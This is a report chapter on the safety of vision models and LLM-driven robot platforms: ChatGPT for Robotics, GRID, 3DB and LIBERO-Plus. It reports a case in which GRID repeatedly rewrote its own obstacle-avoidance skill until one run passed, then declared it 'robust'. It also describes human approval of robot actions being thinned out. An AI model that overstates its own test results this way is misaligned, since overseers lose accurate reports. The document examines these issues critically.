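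The team then tried patterned objects in AirSim. In the landing test, a network estimated the pad's position from a downward-facing camera, and a simple controller steered the drone toward it. Microsoft's December 2020 blog post *Unadversarial examples* reports that in clear air the drone always landed correctly on both the patterned pad and the standard grey and white one. In fog it landed correctly every time on the patterned pad but only 60% of the time on the standard one. In thicker fog it landed correctly just over 70% of the time on the patterned pad and never on the standard one.

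These differences are striking, but the test was easy in some respects. The team had trained the position-finding network on 20,000 AirSim images, so neither the network nor the drone had to cope with the differences between simulation and reality. The grey pad was also a weak baseline. A brightly painted pad, or one with the printed markers that roboticists already use, would have better tested whether the optimised pattern is worth the effort. Such markers also have drawbacks, including short range and poor accuracy at some angles.

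For a physical test, Salman and colleagues printed patches on a home inkjet printer and taped them to four household objects. They photographed each object from 18 positions, with and without its patch. The percentages in the paper correspond to these counts:

| Object | Correct without patch | Correct with patch |
|---|---|---|
| Toy racing car | 4 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| Eggnog container | 4 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
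| Coffee pot | 7 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| Toy warplane | 12 of 18 | 15 of 18 |

The patches helped every time, but more than half of the improvement came from the car. A gain of three photographs out of 18 could easily be luck. Microsoft's post gives higher figures for the car, 46% without the patch and 96% with it, but neither is possible with 18 photographs, so the paper is the safer source.

The method suits equipment that the robot's operator owns, such as landing pads, charging stations, pallets and factory parts. Road signs are harder. A road authority controls them, but cars from many manufacturers would have to read the same pattern with different networks, and human drivers would still need to understand the sign. Designers often don't control the objects that a robot most needs to avoid hitting. The method can't help with pedestrians, stray animals or debris, because no one can put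 a patch on them in advance. It also can't help detect the poachers in Kapoor's thermal-camera project, who would not wear a patch.

### Finding failures with 3DB

When engineers can't redesign an object, they can at least find out when a vision model fails to recognize it. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool for doing this in simulation. The user supplies three-dimensional models of objects and a set of backgrounds, then chooses which conditions to vary, such as the object's angle, its distance or the lighting. The tool renders many combinations, runs the vision model on each image, and shows the conditions under which the vision model failed.

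The team used it to examine ResNet-18, which is smaller than ResNet-50 and labels 69.8% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. Its average accuracy was five times lower when the background was a grey pier than when it was a factory yard. When the team replaced the surfaces of objects with animal skins, accuracy fell by 90–95% on images that the network had got right before, and the network tended to name the animal instead of the object.

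Some failures appeared only when two conditions occurred together. The network usually recognised an orange at twice its normal size, but not in front of one sunlit mountain scene. Testing size and background separately would have missed this. Such failures are a good reason to use simulation, since photographing an orange at every size in front of hundreds of backgrounds would take far too long.

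The tool also lets engineers test explanations for a network's mistakes. The team noticed that the network did worse on a coffee mug when the inside was visible, and suspected that it relied on seeing coffee there. They rendered the mug with different mixtures of coffee, milk and water. From 79% of the viewpoints, at least one mixture changed the network's answer. The whole test took one person less than a day. However, the network recognised this particular mug only 13.4% of the time even in an easy pose on a white background, so its answers may have been unstable for other reasons too.

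Leclerc and colleagues then checked whether the simulated failures also happened in reality. They built a digital copy of a real room and selected ten rendered scenes for each object, five that the network got right and five that it got wrong. They recreated each scene in the room as closely as they could and photographed it. The network's success or failure on the photograph matched the simulation 85% of the time. A useless simulation would have matched about 50% of the time, so this is evidence that the tool finds real weaknesses. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as a hammer and a drill, whose reflections are hard to model.

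The 85% figure applies to scenes that the team could both render and rebuild by hand. It is not the rate of failure in ordinary use, which depends on how often each condition occurs. 3DB also searches only the conditions that the user includes, so it will not show that a model fails with a wet lens if the user never thought to test one.

### Later denoisers and robot control models

The three papers tested networks that are now old, and certified accuracy improved soon afterwards. The main advance came from diffusion models, which generate images by starting with random noise and removing it in stages. This makes them very good at removing Gaussian noise, which is all that denoised smoothing requires of a denoiser. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, combined an existing diffusion model with an existing classifier and reached 71% certified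 accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, compared with 33% for the earlier denoised smoothing. Part of the gain came from a much stronger classifier.

The radii are still tiny compared with the changes that weather makes to an image. A radius of 0.5, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, changes each pixel by a third of a grey level. A radius of 3, near the top of the range that ImageNet papers usually report, changes each pixel by only two grey levels.

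Ordinary changes in conditions remained a serious problem for robots in 2025. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models that control a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. They varied seven factors in simulated household tasks, including lighting, background and camera position. Modest changes to the camera's viewpoint or the arm's starting position cut success rates from 95% to below 30%.

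Those models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. But a warehouse worker can easily knock a camera out of place while cleaning, so an operator should repeat this test on any model before relying on it. Mounting the camera firmly and checking its position before each shift would also reduce the risk.

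## Language models that program robots: from ChatGPT to GRID

Until 2023, engineers wrote the programs for the robots in Kapoor's projects, even when a neural network handled vision or steering. In February of that year, he and three colleagues at Microsoft described how ChatGPT could write these programs instead. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), which reads and writes text, including code. LLMs are a type of foundation model, a large neural network trained on broad data and reused for many tasks.

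Vemprala, Bonatti and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT for Robotics*, set out a method with four steps:

1. Engineers write a library of functions that the robot can carry out, such as flying to a given position, and give each one a descriptive name.
2. A prompt describes the task to ChatGPT and lists the functions it may use.
3. ChatGPT writes a program. The user checks it by reading it or running it in a simulator, then explains in ordinary language what needs fixing.
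4. Once the user is satisfied, the program goes onto the robot.

The library provides some protection, because a flying function can include its own obstacle avoidance, whichever program calls it. But engineers have to describe the functions well. When the team gave ChatGPT the names of some kitchen functions without explaining them, it added inputs that nobody had defined, such as a cooking time.

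Microsoft Research's 2023 blog post *ChatGPT for Robotics* contrasts an engineer "in the loop", who writes and corrects code, with a possibly non-technical user "on the loop", who monitors the robot and gives feedback. In practice this user is still in the loop, since the program doesn't reach the robot without their approval. However, they approve the whole program rather than each action the robot takes.

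### A drone program with a hidden error

In one of the paper's examples, a simulated drone had to reach a goal without hitting anything, using a sensor that measured the distance to the nearest obstacle straight ahead. The prompt listed functions for reading the drone's position and heading, turning it and flying it somewhere, and specified that headings were in degrees. The user asked for a program that moved the drone in small steps, and only when at least 10 metres ahead were clear. Otherwise the drone should turn until it found a clear direction, take a step that way and face the goal again.

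ChatGPT wrote a program that moved the drone 5 metres at a time and turned it by 30 degrees when something blocked it. The user noticed that the drone didn't turn back toward the goal after a step, and that the program ignored the drone's current heading when it worked out where to step. ChatGPT corrected both faults.

The corrected code, as printed, still has a dangerous error. It passes the heading in degrees to Python's sine and cosine functions, which expect radians. If the drone turned to a heading of 30 degrees to avoid an obstacle, Python would read that as 30 radians, which is equivalent to about 279 degrees. The drone would check for clear air in one direction and then fly 5 metres in another, 111 degrees away. The user doesn't mention this in either comment. The paper prints only excerpts, so the program the team flew may have been different.

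A simulator might not reveal the error either. At a heading of zero, degrees and radians are the same, so a drone with a goal straight ahead and nothing in the way would step in the right direction. Experience with ChatGPT would not help much, because it converted degrees to radians correctly in another of the paper's examples, a wind turbine inspection.

### What a non-expert can catch

A user with no technical training can still catch many mistakes. The paper's model example of a clear prompt is a request for a household robot to make an omelette. ChatGPT's program pours the eggs into the pan, turns on the stove as its last step and prints "Enjoy your omelette!" Anyone who cooks would see that the eggs are raw and the stove is still on. Simulation exposes other mistakes. The drone program printed in the paper never updates the position it recorded at the start, so in open air the drone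 would fly 5 metres and stay there, which anyone watching would notice.

Non-experts are much less likely to spot wrong units, swapped coordinates or a fault that appears only at certain headings. Asking them to check more carefully won't help, but an engineer could add a rule to the flying function that rejects any move in a direction other than the one the sensor last checked. The rule would block such moves whatever code ChatGPT had written. It is a small safety specification of the kind Kapoor had worked on with Sadigh.

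Vemprala and colleagues also tried the method on a real drone, a robot arm that stacked blocks, and several simulated robots. They reported conversations and videos but no success rates, so the paper shows that the method can work but not how often. They warned that LLMs eventually give wrong answers and "should not be given full control of the robotics pipeline", especially where safety is critical.

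### GRID and its two models

Later that year, Kapoor's new company introduced GRID (General Robot Intelligence Development), a platform for building robot programs. *GRID* (Vemprala, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a paper with Kapoor as last author, describes how software can do much of the checking. One LLM, the actor, proposes a plan, and another, the critic, suggests changes until the plan is settled. The actor then writes the code and uses error messages and simulator results to revise it until it works.

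A person can comment at any stage but doesn't have to. In one example, a user asked GRID to find a safe place for a drone to land in an aerial image, then did nothing more. GRID used one model to describe the scene, another to outline the grass and a third to estimate which parts of it were flat. All the paper's tests took place in simulation, so a bad choice would have done no harm, but the same process could pick a weed-covered pond, which is also flat and green. The process the paper describes doesn't require anyone to approve a program before it moves to a real robot.

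Vemprala and colleagues report that several rounds of checking reduced errors, but they don't say by how much. They used GPT-4 for reasoning and coding. If the same model is both actor and critic, it is likely to miss some of its own mistakes for the same reasons it made them. The simulator is a more independent check because it calculates what the robot would do.

The paper's safety section deals mainly with "bugs or incompleteness in AI engineering". It lists existing approaches that researchers could test on GRID, including barrier functions and formal proofs, and calls the safety of foundation models in robots an open problem. In the meantime, it relies partly on Responsible AI Licenses, which forbid certain uses of the software. These licences are poorly suited to dealing with bugs, because they may deter customers from misusing a drone but can't stop a software error from making it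 fly the wrong way.

### Skills or a single large model

By October 2025, General Robotics had tried GRID on two robot arms, a drone, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. *Agentic Architectures for Robotics* (2025), a paper issued under the company's name, argues for building robot programs out of skills. A skill is a bounded capability, such as detecting an object or planning a grasp, that other software can call. The main alternative is to train one large model that turns camera images and instructions directly into movement. That approach has attracted far more investment. According to GeekWire, Physical Intelligence, which builds foundation models for robots, has raised more than $2 billion, while General Robotics has raised nearly $34 million.

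The company argues that single models need expensive demonstrations, may copy the movements without learning the task, and are hard to diagnose when they fail. With skills, an engineer can inspect each part. If an arm drops an apple, the engineer can check whether the detector outlined the right object, whether the grasp was sensible and whether the arm went where the program sent it. A person can also read the plan before the robot acts. When the team asked for a cup with a drink can on it, GRID listed moving the can as a separate step before picking up the cup.

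This advantage has limits. Many of the skills are themselves neural networks, so an engineer can find out that the detector failed without learning why. Failures can also come from how the parts fit together. In one of the company's tests, a depth model sent about five updates a second. When the team added a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, the rate fell to about one a second because the program waited for the slowest model before continuing. Each model was working correctly, but a moving robot with a depth map up to a second old could have hit something. The team fixed the problem by letting the models run separately.

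How much a person can check in advance also depends on which mode GRID is running in. In one, it writes a complete program, which someone can read before the robot moves. In the other, it calls one skill at a time and uses each result to choose the next. This lets it retry a failed grasp, but a person has no complete program to approve beforehand and can only read a log afterwards.

The paper says GRID solved problems that current single models cannot, but the team did not run one for comparison. It did test three coding assistants, Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot, on programming a robot arm to pick up an object and put it down. All three succeeded within three attempts when they could use GRID's skills and standard robot commands, although Copilot needed some manual guidance. Without the skills, all three failed. Codex wrote a fixed position for the apple into its program, which would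 work only if the apple was there. Copilot's program steered toward a patch of colour but had no way to measure how far away it was or determine when to stop.

These results support using tested skills, at least with the assistants of 2025. Newer assistants may need less help. But the results come from one task, designed by the company that sells the skills, and they do not show that skills are safer than a single large model. A camera knocked out of place badly affected the single models in *LIBERO-Plus*, and it would probably also cause errors in a GRID arm that uses its camera to work out where to grasp.

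### Who approved the robot's actions in 2025

In one of the 2025 experiments, a humanoid robot had to pick up a bag of crisps, find the nearest person and hand them the bag. The team "manually approved each step" because the robot had no effective emergency stop. This was a sensible precaution, but it was not part of GRID's design, and the paper does not describe it for the other robots.

In another experiment, GRID wrote a new skill and evaluated the result itself. The skill had to make a simulated wheeled robot drive for 60 seconds without collisions, using one camera and a model that estimates depth. The robot collided during the first logged run, so GRID widened the part of the image checked for obstacles and made the check more sensitive, but the robot collided again. GRID then moved the check to the upper part of the image. After that change, the robot stopped and turned when it met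 an obstacle, and GRID called the skill "robust for obstacle avoidance".

That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. By the calculation used earlier for certification flights, a single clean minute can't rule out a robot that crashes in 95% of its minutes. Rewriting the program until a run succeeds also makes a lucky pass more likely. If three versions each crash in half of their runs, and each is run once, there is an 88% chance that at least one passes. About 300 clean runs of the final version, in varied surroundings, would lower the crash rate that can't be ruled out from 95% to 1%, and a simulator could easily do that many runs. A person who knew the robot might also have asked whether a check on the upper part of the image would miss something low, such as a pallet.

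### The cost of thinking in the cloud

GRID runs most of its skills on remote computers, because a robot's own computer can't run many large models at once. The company measured the delay from Seattle to a data centre in the western United States. With the fastest processor it tested, an object detector took an average of 0.22 seconds to receive an image and return an answer, and a vision-language model took 1.38 seconds.

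The effect on safety is easiest to see in the earlier stopping example, in which the robot had 7.67 metres to stop and braked at 4 m/s². That calculation assumed it reacted instantly. With a delay of $t$ seconds, its highest safe speed $v$ satisfies

$$v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 4} = 7.67$$

The robot's safe speed is 7.8 m/s with no delay, 7.0 m/s if it has to wait for the object detector, and 4.1 m/s if it has to wait for the vision-language model. On the slowest processor the company tested, the vision-language model took 3.3 seconds, which would limit the robot to just over 2 m/s.

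These delays are averages, but a robot also has to be safe when the network is slow. Simulated network trouble made control messages take roughly two or three times as long. GRID therefore keeps walking control and emergency fallbacks on the robot. That is the right choice, because a robot that loses its connection must still be able to stop.

### GRID builds its own skills

In September 2026, General Robotics (2026) announced that GRID could handle the whole process itself. Given a task, it works out which skills it needs, trains and tests them in simulations it builds, puts them on the robot, monitors failures and decides what to change. The company says this has cut the time needed to set up a new robot from a month to as little as two hours, and that GRID can create and deploy a new skill in as little as two days.

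The announcement doesn't mention a person approving a skill before it reaches a robot. Kapoor told GeekWire that setting up a robot used to take a team of experts and that the new system would "magnify and accelerate each engineer's capability". This suggests that engineers are still involved, but not that one has to approve each skill. Customers may well have their own approval procedures.

In 2023, engineers wrote the functions, and ChatGPT could only combine them or build on them. People have been giving up that control, and GRID now creates skills as well as combining them. Koetsier, in *Nvidia-Backed Robot Platform Says AI Wrote 80% Of Its Code*, reports the company's claim that AI also wrote most of GRID's own code. That code may be good, but if the same kind of model writes the program, the skills and the tests, one misunderstanding can affect all three. Unless somebody signs off each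 skill, it also becomes hard to apply Kapoor's rule that every mistake should be traceable to a responsible human.

In a short company profile for a retail trade show, General Robotics describes its approach as "interpretable, and built for safety-critical use". This doesn't directly contradict the 2023 warning, which was about giving LLMs full control, but the claim needs evidence that the 2025 paper and the 2026 announcement don't provide. Neither gives a failure rate for robots working at customers' sites. GRID monitors failures, so the company should be able to calculate one. The most useful figures would be failures per thousand attempts and how often a person had to step in, for each skill and site.

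There may not be much field data yet. Kapoor told GeekWire that the company had roughly a dozen customers. According to the notes to ScaleApp Podcasts' *One Brain, Infinite Robots. Ashish Kapoor Scales Up General Robotics*, he spoke to 150 large enterprises that had each spent more than $100 million on robots, and found none using them in production. That helps explain why the company emphasizes speed so much. It also means many customers will have little experience of their own to draw on when judging an AI-written skill.

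### Unsafe instructions and missing context

All the failures so far were accidents. Robey and colleagues argued in April 2026 that AI-controlled robots can also be led into unsafe actions and need several layers of context-aware safeguards. GRID's design helps somewhat, because its standard commands keep the LLM from controlling the robot's motors directly and its logs let an investigator reconstruct what happened.

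But a harmful task can consist entirely of permitted skills. General Robotics demonstrated its 2026 system with an arm that pours liquid from a test tube into a beaker. The same movement is dangerous if the liquid is corrosive and someone's hand is in the way. Checking the pouring skill alone would not reveal this danger, because it comes from the surroundings.

*Agentic Architectures for Robotics* comes closest to checking context in an experiment where GRID judged drone flights against US aviation rules. GRID rejected a roof scan at 420 feet because nothing in the request showed that the building was tall enough to allow that height, which is a sound reading of the rule. Given only a list of seven coordinates for another flight, it replied that the flight needed permission from air traffic control because several airports were within five miles. It rated the risk as medium, although the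 coordinates trace a route straight across Seattle–Tacoma International Airport.

GRID correctly required permission, but an operator who saw only "medium" might not have realised that the drone would cross the runways of a major airport. An ordinary program that compared the route with a map of restricted airspace would have caught this every time. Similarly, a speed limit or an emergency stop built into the robot works even if the LLM misinterprets the situation or someone gives it misleading input.
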